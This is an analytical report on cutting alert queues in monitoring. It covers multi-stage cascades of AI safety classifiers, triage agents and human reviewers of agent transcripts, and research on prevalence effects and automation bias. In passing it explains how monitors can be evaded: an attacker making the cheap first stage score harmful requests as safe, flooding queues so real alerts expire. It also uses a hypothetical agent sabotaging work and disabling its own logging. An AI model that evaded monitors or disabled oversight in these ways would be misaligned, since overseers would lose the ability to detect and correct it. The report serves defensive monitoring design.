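*Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a section of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council's manual for American bank examiners, says that the volume of alerts "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels". A bank may therefore consider its staffing when it sets thresholds. But management must also document the thresholds, retest them periodically and explain why they suit the bank's risks, which would be hard to do if the bank had considered only staffing.

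### Adding a triage agent

Suppose a triage agent reads every flag before a person does, and passes on 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. On average, 8.1 of the 9 true flags and 100 of the 10,000 false ones remain. Precision rises from 0.09% to 7.5%, or about 1 true flag in 13. If the reviewer then recognises 70% of the true cases, the company catches 5.7 of the original 10 on average.

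The table compares this with other arrangements. In all of them, reviewers are assumed to recognise 70% of the true cases they see, although people's miss rates depend on how rare the cases are. In the last row, a lower threshold is assumed to give the monitor 98% recall and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Arrangement | Flags people read | Monthly cost of their reviews | True cases they see | True cases caught |
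|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read every flag | 10,009 | $500,000 | 9 | 6.3 |
| People read the top 2,000 | 2,000 | $100,000 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Triage agent, then people | 108 | $5,400 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Lower threshold, triage agent, then people | 1,009 | $50,000 | 8.8 | 6.2 |

Each month, the triage agent saves about $495,000 in human reviews but misses 0.63 of a case that people would have caught. This is worthwhile unless a missed case costs more than about $785,000. The company can then recover most of the loss by spending part of the saving on a lower threshold for the monitor. At 10 cents a flag, the agent would cost $1,000 a month in the third arrangement and $10,000 in the fourth. The calculation for the fourth optimistically assumes that the agent judges the extra, lower-scoring flags as accurately as the others.

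A true case dropped at one stage cannot be recovered later, so overall recall is the product of the stages' recalls. Here that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 57%. No stage misses more than 30% of the true cases it receives, but together they miss 43%. Another filter with 90% recall would lower overall recall to 51%. Precision would probably improve again, so a company that tracked only precision would think each new filter had helped.

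### When the stages share blind spots

Multiplying the stages' results gives an exact overall figure if the team measures each stage on the cases that reach it. If the team instead tests every stage separately on one common set of cases, the product can be wrong, because multiplying then assumes that the stages' errors are independent.

Suppose a monitor and a triage agent each catch 90% of harmful transcripts when tested alone, and the agent reviews only what the monitor flags. If their errors are independent, their combined recall is 81%. If both miss exactly the same transcripts, it is 90%, because the agent catches every harmful transcript the monitor flags. If they miss entirely different ones, it is 80%. Shared blind spots therefore make the chain's recall higher than the product of the two individual rates.

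Shared blind spots are harmful when a company relies on one monitor to catch what another misses. Suppose two monitors run side by side, each with 90% recall, and either can raise a flag. Their combined recall would be 99% if their errors were independent, but it stays at 90% if their blind spots are identical.

A chain also works less well when its stages make the same mistakes about harmless transcripts. These transcripts reach the triage agent only if the monitor has wrongly flagged them, and the agent may wrongly flag them too. An agent that flags 1% of ordinary transcripts might flag 20% of these. Human reviewers would then receive 2,000 false flags instead of 100, and precision would be 0.4% instead of 7.5%. A company should therefore test its triage agent on real flags from its own monitor, not on general traffic.

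### Research on cheap and expensive monitors

AI developers use the same arrangement, called a cascade, to save computing costs. The cheap stage is often a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model it watches. The expensive stage is a large language model (LLM). Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate the cost as:

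total cost = cost of the cheap stage + f × cost of the expensive stage

Here f is the share of harmless items that the cheap stage passes on. The formula omits harmful items because they are so rare. In tests on requests about biological weapons, the best cascades cost less than a tenth as much as running the largest classifier on everything, with little loss of performance. Some did slightly better than the largest classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two stages made different mistakes, so the cheap stage removed many more would-be false positives than true positives.

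Other developers report similar savings. Kramár and colleagues send a request to an LLM only if the probe's score falls between two thresholds, and otherwise let the probe decide. Their cascade used the LLM on under 10% of requests and cost about a fiftieth as much as the LLM alone. Its measured error was also lower, though the error bars overlap. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and a stronger set of classifiers checks what it flags. The system adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor, and refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of use. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper on the system, reports that it costs a fortieth as much to run as a single-stage version.

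A false positive rate of 0.05% is low for automatic refusals but would still be high for a human queue, because it would produce 5,000 false flags in 10 million transcripts.

The savings also depend on how expensive the later stage is. Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, put a small, fast model in front of an LLM that reviewed requests for safety. The first version of the study reported a saving of 23.9%, but this fell to 4.3% once the cost of the small model was included. At a more cautious threshold, the pair cost 4.7% more than the LLM alone. The LLM cost only $72 per million requests, so there was little to save. The cost of the small model matters much less when the later stage is a person who costs $50 per flag.

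Several papers study which items the cheap stage should pass to the expensive model. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) trains a second probe to predict how much the expensive model would improve the answer, and passes on the items with the largest predicted gain. Passing on the items the first probe is unsure about ignores whether the expensive model would do any better. In one example, the first probe wrongly classified a question about damaging someone's car as harmless, with high confidence. A rule based on uncertainty would not have passed the question on, but the second probe did. With a budget that allowed the expensive model on 35% of items, the method's accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than the uncertainty rule's. When the expensive model was weaker than the first probe, calling it more often could make the results worse.

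*CascadeFilter* (2026) sets the thresholds of a three-stage cascade together to find the cheapest combination that meets a target accuracy. Setting them together makes sense because the first threshold affects how much work every later stage receives. But accuracy is the wrong target when harmful items are so rare. For the same reason, the guarantee on accuracy that Pona and colleagues offer has limited value here, and their guarantee on the budget is more useful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses a more suitable measure than accuracy, plotting detection at a fixed budget against the cost per transcript.

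A threshold that meets a recall target on one set of data may fail to meet it on another. Li chose thresholds that missed 5% of positives in one half of the data, then applied them to the other half. The miss rate there exceeded 5% in roughly half of the trials. On tasks with 100 to 200 positive examples, it was at least 10–17% in the worst 5% of trials. Li recommends using several hundred positives or adding a safety margin. At 9 true flags a month, the company in the example would need almost three years to collect 300, so it will probably have to use artificial cases and leave a wide margin.

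All of these results come from fixed tests, but attackers can adapt. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if someone finds a way to make the first stage score a harmful request as safe with high confidence, the request never reaches the stronger stage. Their tests did not include attackers targeting the cascade. The first stage's average recall is therefore a poor guide to how often it will catch someone who has learned what it misses.

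### Other ways to shrink the queue

Giving the monitor better features, or information to score, is the only method here that can remove false flags without losing true ones. ING could have ranked alerts by the amount of money as well as the percentage change, and combined each customer's accounts. The danger is that a team chooses features that fit the cases it already knows. The FFIEC gives the example of a filter that flags only cash activity above $10,000 a day, even though people who want to avoid attention commonly deposit slightly less. It also warns against comparing an account only with its own past. A cheque-cashing business that has always deposited large sums of cash looks normal by that standard, even though such businesses usually withdraw cash rather than deposit it.

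Grouping related alerts saves reading time, but a reviewer may clear a real alert along with the routine ones around it.

A suppression list makes the monitor ignore activity that matches a known harmless pattern, such as a nightly backup. If 500 routine jobs cause all 10,000 false flags, as in the earlier grouping example, listing those jobs would remove every false flag. But if one of the 9 true flags comes from an attacker who has taken over a listed job, the list would hide that flag too, and the monitor's recall would fall from 90% to 80% even as its precision rose sharply. Narrow entries limit the damage. An entry might cover one job doing one thing on one machine, and expire after a few months. The monitor should also keep a record of what it suppresses so that someone can check it later.

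With automatic closure, the monitor still raises the flag, but software clears it without a person reading it, based on a fixed rule, a low score from a triage agent or the flag's age. This keeps a better record than suppression does. However, a closed flag looks like a reviewed one in the statistics, and a rule based on past decisions will repeat past mistakes. At ING, the 49 dismissals would have been strong evidence for closing the fiftieth alert automatically. If the software closes flags by age, an attacker can flood the queue with harmless oddities and wait for the real alert to expire.

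### Waiting before acting

A team can also delay its response to see whether more evidence arrives. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* models this choice for intrusion alerts and calculates how long a firm should wait before acting on one. The optimal policy is often too complicated to use, so the paper also proposes a simpler "myopic" policy. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than two common alternatives, a Bayes policy and "m-strike" policies, which act after a set number of alerts.

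The odds formula shows why waiting for another transcript can help. Suppose one agent in a million is sabotaging its work, and the monitor flags 90% of a saboteur's transcripts and 0.1% of a normal agent's. After one flag, the odds of sabotage are about 1 to 1,100. A flag on the next transcript would raise them to about 0.8 to 1, while a clean transcript would lower them to about 1 to 11,000. These figures assume that the flags are independent, but often they are not, because a harmless agent with an unusual job may set off the monitor every day.

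How long an alert can safely wait for review depends on how quickly harm builds up. The agent at Meta exposed data for only two hours. Banks have more time, because the FFIEC says the 30-day deadline for filing a report starts when a review finds the activity suspicious, not when the monitor flags it. The review must still take place within a reasonable time. ING first reported the company with the 49 alerts more than three years after the first alert.

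Waiting for a second alert also fails if only one ever comes, so an m-strike policy would have missed the insider at the supercomputing centre.

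## What rarity does to human reviewers

The comparison of review arrangements assumed that reviewers recognise 70% of the true cases they see, whether one flag in 13 is real or one in 1,100. The share is probably lower in the longer queue, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Nearly all the evidence comes from visual search, in which people decide whether a picture contains a certain kind of object, so it is uncertain how far the effect applies to someone reading a case file.

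### Hasty key presses

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people search cluttered images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. The researchers proposed that people who keep correctly answering "no" start to give up sooner, before they reach the rare target. Wolfe told elEconomista about a similar experiment in which 13 volunteers looked for guns and knives in luggage. They missed about 7% of the weapons when half of the bags held one, and about 30% when 2% did.

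Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), objected that many of these misses happen because people get used to pressing "no" and press it again just as they notice the target. To test this, they asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among up to 17 other objects, such as toys, birds and clothes. Half of them could press a key during the next image to reverse their last answer. The table gives the share of tools missed.

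| Images with a tool | No corrections allowed | Corrections allowed: first answers | Corrections allowed: final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Letting people correct their answers removed most of the extra misses on rare tools. People who couldn't correct their answers slowed down by about a sixth of a second after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them about the mistake. It seems they had often seen the tool but answered too fast.

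The result has not held up well. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) gave people the same chance to correct themselves with realistic luggage images, and the prevalence effect remained. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, add that their own earlier experiment also failed to reproduce the result, and that Mitroff later published evidence for the prevalence effect. The findings may differ because a hammer among toys is obvious once seen, whereas a weapon in a packed bag can look like something else. In any case, a slip of the hand is unlikely to explain a mistake made at the end of an hour's review.

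### Screeners, radiologists and very rare items

Training doesn't seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found it in newly trained airport screeners. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled the results of 29 publications and found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

The best evidence from real work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the ordinary workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. Cancers remained rare, rising from about 0.3% to about 1% of cases, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of these radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one session, knowing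 that it was a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the service had missed 30% in the ordinary workload. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues think that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the radiologists believed that real patients depended on them. But people who know that researchers are checking their answers may also look harder. In a 2003 laboratory study of radiologists, Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy, though their later reanalysis showed that prevalence changed the radiologists' confidence. The 30% also isn't an estimate of what the service normally misses, because Evans and colleagues deliberately included some cancers that a radiologist had already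 overlooked.

One in a hundred is still common by the standards of an alert queue. The main source on rarer targets is *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014), which analysed millions of searches by players of Airport Scanner, a smartphone game. Players' detection of an item fell roughly with the logarithm of its frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. The fit was close (adjusted R² of 0.92), and players did extremely badly on the rarest items. Rare items may also have been unfamiliar, and the game data can't easily separate the effects of rarity and unfamiliarity. The distinction may not matter much to someone running a queue, since sabotage is both rare and unfamiliar to a reviewer who has never seen a case.

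These were rare kinds of target, which is different from targets being rare overall. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* separates the two by holding the total number of targets constant and changing the mix of two kinds. People missed more of whichever kind was rarer. A reviewer who escalates minor rule-breaking every day may therefore still be poorly prepared for the one transcript that shows sabotage. (Planted practice targets seem to have the same limit: Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that they mainly helped people find more of the same kind.)

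### A stricter criterion

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate how well people can see a target from how willing they are to report one. It assumes that each item gives the observer some amount of evidence, and that the observer answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from targets and from harmless items, in standard deviations. The criterion is written c, and a higher value means that the observer demands more evidence:

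d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the reviewer's recall, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer calls harmful. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

In Fleck and Mitroff's results, among people who couldn't make corrections, the hit rate fell from 90% when tools were common to 69% when they were rare, while the false alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.06%. These averages give a d′ of 3.7 in both conditions, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.4. People could tell tools from other objects equally well in both conditions, but were more reluctant to say "yes" when tools were rare. However, the calculation is based on only about 13 false alarms in total, and a habit of pressing "no" too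 quickly could produce the same pattern.

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons and also found a stricter criterion at low prevalence, by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity didn't change reliably. The true shift is probably smaller, because the larger studies found smaller shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. But it would have to be much smaller to put the direction in doubt.

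A stricter criterion can be sensible because, as Evans and colleagues point out, it is usually wise to be slow to report something very unlikely. In the transcript example, suppose that reviewers would miss 12% of true cases and wrongly escalate 5% of false flags if the two were equally common. If rarity makes them strict enough to miss 30% of true cases, as in the mammography study, but they can still tell true cases from false flags equally well, they will wrongly escalate only about 1.1% of false flags.

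| | True cases caught a month | False flags escalated a month |
|---|---|---|
| Looser criterion | 7.9 | 500 |
| Stricter criterion | 6.3 | 109 |

The stricter reviewers miss 1.6 more cases and make 391 fewer pointless escalations. If each escalation costs $500 to investigate, the looser criterion costs about $121,000 for each extra case caught. A company should want looser reviewers if it puts the loss from a missed case at $1 million, but not if it puts the loss at $50,000. However, the reviewers' criterion shifts with the rarity of the cases, and nobody has set it with these costs in mind.

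### Giving up the search early

Wolfe and colleagues proposed the other mechanism in 2005. In their account, rarity lowers people's quitting threshold, which is how long they will search before concluding that nothing is there.

Both mechanisms increase misses, but their other effects differ. A stricter criterion reduces false alarms and doesn't necessarily change how long a review takes. With a lower quitting threshold, people spend less time on harmless items, and false alarms should stay about the same or fall slightly because people look at less of each item.

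People probably miss rare targets both because they search less thoroughly and because they apply a stricter criterion. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) summarises eye-tracking experiments showing that people often never look directly at a rare target, and that when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it than if it were common. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students on targets that appeared in 10% of images, and the students who searched longer before answering "no" did much better (a correlation of 0.79). In the mammography results, the formulas above give the radiologists a d′ of about 1.8 in the test session and 1.4 in the clinic. This would fit a less thorough search in addition to a stricter criterion, but 50 cancers are too few to be sure of the drop.

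The distinction determines what a manager can fix. If the problem is the criterion, the reviewer has seen the evidence and the manager can still use it. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) asked people on a medical labelling platform for the probability that a blood cell was cancerous, instead of a yes or no. This reduced misses, and correcting for people's tendency to guess too low improved the results further. A team could likewise ask alert reviewers for a probability and set the cut-off for escalation itself. But no correction will help if the reviewer stopped reading before the incriminating step.

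Forcing people to slow down has a poor record as a remedy for early quitting. According to Peltier and Becker, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets raised detection of rare ones, and false alarms rose too. Choosing different reviewers might help more. In a 40-person experiment by Schwark and colleagues, three participants found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them, so a team's average miss rate may hide very large differences between its members.

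Adding reviewers can even increase the share of true cases missed if the majority decides. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students classified blood cells after learning what share were cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of those, and majority votes of three, five or seven students missed more. This follows from the arithmetic of voting. If three reviewers each recognise 40% of true cases and their errors are independent, a majority will recognise only 35%. If any one of them can escalate, together they will catch 78%, or less if they tend to miss the same cases, but they will also make more false escalations.

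Dewis and colleagues offer a third explanation, that people's minds wander. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. But it doesn't fully explain the effect, because participants whose minds had wandered took longer to answer "no", while the group with rare targets answered "no" faster overall. The experiment measured mind wandering without controlling it, so it gives only indirect evidence that a more engaging task would reduce misses.

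### When a category widens

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue. As blue dots became less frequent, people began to call some purple dots blue. The same happened with threatening faces and with research proposals. People began to reject harmless proposals as unethical once clearly unethical ones had become scarce. In signal-detection terms, people loosened their criterion and so raised more false alarms. An alert team with this tendency would escalate increasingly trivial oddities as real cases became rarer.

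Feedback seems to explain much of the difference between the two effects. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a T among Ls in two experiments, with targets in either 80% or 20% of displays. In the first, 106 people learned after each answer whether they were right. When targets were rare, they missed more of them and searched for less time before answering "no". In the second, 98 people got no feedback. Rarity had no reliable effect on their misses or search times, but it increased their false alarms.

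Cox suggests that feedback makes people sure that targets are rare, because it keeps confirming their "no" answers, while people without feedback start to wonder whether they are missing targets and lower their standards for answering "yes". Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts towards a strict criterion in studies that gave feedback after every answer, which fits this account. In tasks closer to real work, leaving out feedback has usually removed the prevalence effect without clearly reversing it. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, found a reversal that was not statistically significant. It also found that people who received feedback during a block with few targets stayed stricter in the next block. A reviewer who moves to a new queue might likewise keep the criterion they used in the old one.

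People can learn that targets are rare without feedback if they are told. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* limits the claim to people who don't already know the prevalence. That would explain why Fleck and Mitroff found the usual effect without giving feedback in the main task, as did the blood-cell experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed. Participants in both had been told how common the targets were. It doesn't explain why people also missed more of the rare targets in Dewis and colleagues' experiment, where they got no feedback and apparently weren't told the prevalence. The task was very like Cox's. The targets were rarer than in Cox's (10% compared with 20%), and different people saw the rare and common targets, but it's unclear whether either difference matters.

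Most alert reviewers know that nearly every flag is false, which should make them stricter about what they escalate. But they seldom learn whether they cleared a flag correctly, which should weaken the effect. The feedback they do get is probably lopsided, because an investigator may send back an escalated flag as harmless, while a wrongly cleared one usually stays closed. Lopsided feedback seems likely to make reviewers stricter, since the errors they hear about are mostly false alarms. Cox's experiment can't test this, because participants got feedback on every answer or on none.

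Stressing misses can make people more willing to flag a case. In a simulated mammography task by Kunar and colleagues, exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people so ready to report cancer that the usual effect of rarity reversed. A team that has just had a scandal over a missed case might react similarly for a while.

### From pictures to case files and transcripts

Reviewing a bank alert or an agent's transcript is different from looking for a T among Ls. Laboratory searches mostly take seconds, and the answer is usually clear once the person has found the target. A reviewer may spend an hour reading an entire file and still not know whether the activity was harmful. Early quitting should carry over fairly well, because a reviewer also has to search a long transcript and decide when to stop. A shifted criterion seems even more likely to carry over, since the evidence in a file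 is often ambiguous. Both predictions are based only on similarities between the tasks.

The closest experiments used email, and their results conflict. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people 300 emails to handle in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and, as in the smartphone game, accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. However, at 1%, each person received only three attacks.

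In the master's thesis *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the effect with real emails and a larger number of them. Phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or other private information, made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the total. Wei found no significant difference in misses, criterion or sensitivity. The email result therefore needs another replication, though an effect could still exist, particularly as the thesis didn't account for participants' fluency in English.

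In *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, Sarno and Neider (2021) report that making phishing emails rare could reduce people's sensitivity to them, whereas visual search experiments mostly find sensitivity unchanged. Their participants were close to chance at spotting phishing in all three experiments, and overconfident in their ability to do so. When people can barely tell harmful items from harmless ones, that difficulty may be a bigger problem than rarity.

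There is less evidence about people reviewing the work of AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw a coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that didn't show. They were often highly confident when they missed the hidden defects. Some made only generic checks, and some found evidence of a defect but misread it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) likewise found that people missed small but important errors when they read a record of an agent's steps. These experiments show that reading transcripts is hard, but they weren't designed to test whether it gets harder when errors are rare. No published experiment appears to have varied the share of harmful cases among agent transcripts or money-laundering alerts and measured what reviewers missed.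 *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a broader gap, in that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

True alerts can also be much rarer than the targets in these experiments. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets in 2–5% of images, and few went below 1%. In the transcript example, 0.09% of flags are real. If 67 people share the 10,009 flags, each will see a true case about once every seven months. An experiment would need thousands of flags per reviewer to measure a miss rate under those conditions, which may be why nobody has done one.

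If the effect carries over, the kind of automation placed ahead of the reviewers matters. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which software that stops most attacks makes people worse at catching the few that get through. An attacker could also cause this deliberately by setting off many harmless flags. But a triage agent that mainly removes false flags makes true cases a larger share of what people read. With the agent in place, one flag in 13 was real, which is within the range experiments have covered.

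At 70% recognition in both arrangements, people who read every flag caught slightly more cases than reviewers with the agent, 6.3 a month against 5.7. If rarity pushed recognition in the full queue below 63%, the reviewers with the agent would catch more. That drop of seven percentage points is less than half the 18-point difference in the mammography study.

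## How machine advice and false alarms breed complacency

A triage agent changes how often reviewers see a real case. If reviewers also see the agent's verdicts, they may follow those verdicts too readily.

### Three effects in one queue

Suppose the company in the transcript example wants a person to decide every case. Reviewers see all 10,009 flags, each with the triage agent's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious". The agent labels about 9,901 flags benign, and on average 0.9 of those labels is wrong, or about 1 in 11,000. Only about 1 in 1,100 of the monitor's flags is real. Reviewers will soon learn to distrust the monitor and trust the agent, and both will make them more likely to clear flags.

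They can then lose a real case in several ways. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, so a complacent reviewer clears the flag without opening the transcript because the agent called it benign. Automation bias means following a machine's advice against other evidence. A reviewer with this bias opens the transcript, sees that an agent switched off its own logging, and accepts "benign" anyway. The cry-wolf effect means ignoring a system because it usually raises false alarms. It would lead a reviewer to clear the flag even if the company had no triage agent. (The prevalence effect is different again, because people miss rare targets even when no alarm has misled them.)

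Each of these mistakes leaves the same record, a flag closed as harmless. Access logs can show that nobody opened the transcript, but not why someone who opened it reached the wrong conclusion.

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They attribute much disuse to false alarms, which they say often arise because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering the base rate of the event it detects. On this view, the cry-wolf effect is partly caused by a badly set threshold, and telling reviewers to take alerts more seriously won't correct that.

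### A machine that is nearly always right

In the classic 1993 experiment on complacency, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people supervise an automated system and notice when it failed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant system were detecting substantially fewer failures than the others. But when supervising the system was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

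Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise concludes that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not remove it.

Even a reviewer with a single queue probably works in something closer to the multiple-task condition than the single-task one, because every flag competes with the next for the reviewer's time. The agent's reliability will also look constant, because at about 150 reviews a month, a reviewer would see a wrong "benign" roughly once every six years.

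The most relevant recent experiment is *Looks Fine to Me*, in which 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they fixed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

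Seeing the agent fail may restore people's vigilance, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and overall, participants caught about the same share of hidden defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%), so the pattern needs a larger test. If it holds, people reviewing alert queues could lose their vigilance well before the next error, because thousands of correct verdicts come between errors.

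Participants detected 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second. Between the halves, they saw the results of their first three tasks, which suggests that feedback helps, but they had also had more practice and there was no comparison group. Beginner programmers resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A company choosing reviewers should probably give more weight to understanding the work the agents do than to familiarity with agents.

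### Advice against the evidence

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), measured what happens when the machine's advice is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

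| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is very large even for the most experienced group. But a wrong rating on this scale is not necessarily a missed cancer. The researchers also invented the AI's suggestions and made 30% of those after the first ten wrong. A triage agent would be wrong far less often when it labels an alert "benign", so reviewers would have better reason to trust it and fewer chances to learn when they shouldn't.

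Another mammography study examined wrong reassurance, the more dangerous error in an alert queue. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these images less. The advice seems to have affected both how hard they searched and how they judged what they saw, so complacency and automation bias can be difficult to separate in practice.

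False alarms from an AI can sway people too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the results suggest that a triage agent's "suspicious" label could cause unnecessary escalations, especially among the new graduates who staff first-level review at many banks.

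*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs, and studies that did find it under similar conditions had much weaker evidence. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly.

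That is a good reason not to apply the results of the online experiments directly to professional investigators. But the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were experts doing a familiar kind of task, and they still made serious mistakes. An alert reviewer under pressure to finish may also be more like an online worker than an expert helping to test a new tool.

### When less checking is reasonable

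Nobody can check everything, and trying to would defeat the purpose of automation. Before the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, the researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when the stakes were low or they were short of time. Some skipped checks deliberately, and others noticed only afterwards that they had skipped them. One explained, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

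Whether this is a mistake depends on what a check costs and what it would find. As before, a review costs $50 and reviewers recognise 70% of real cases. Suppose catching one averts $300,000 of harm. Without a triage agent, reading one of the monitor's flags then averts about $189 of harm on average, which is more than the review costs. A reviewer who clears flags unread because the monitor "always cries wolf" therefore loses the company money on average, even though almost every flag is false.

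If the agent recognises 90% of real cases, rechecking a flag it has called benign averts only about $19 in losses, so it is sensible to skip the recheck. If the agent recognises only 50%, each recheck averts about $95 and is worth doing.

Reviewers can't tell from experience which of these agents they have. A reviewer who rechecked 1,000 benign verdicts, which would take more than six months, would have a 94% chance of finding no errors if the agent were the better one and a 73% chance if it were the worse one. When errors are this rare, a long run of good results is weak grounds for trust. The company has to estimate the agent's miss rate another way and then decide how much checking it wants, instead of leaving each reviewer to guess.

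The average can also hide kinds of flag that deserve more attention, such as those about agents that can make payments. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends saving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement, by limiting what an agent may do without approval. It also suggests letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes together. Both proposals seem sensible, though reviewing changes together could make it easier to approve a bad step along with the good ones.

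### Quotas, default buttons and blame

A reviewer's incentives can differ from the company's. If managers count closed flags, a reviewer who spends three hours on one strange transcript loses credit for two others that would have been easy to clear. Such a quota discourages reviewers from pursuing their suspicions, even if nobody intended it to.

The evidence on quotas is mostly indirect. The interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* said they checked less when they were in a hurry, and the survey's point about online workers suggests that people paid per task put less effort into each one. At ING, staff dismissed the 49 alerts about one company while the bank was limiting alerts to match its staffing. None of this isolates the effect of a quota. An organisation could test it quite cheaply by removing the target for half of a team and giving both halves the same set of cases with known answers.

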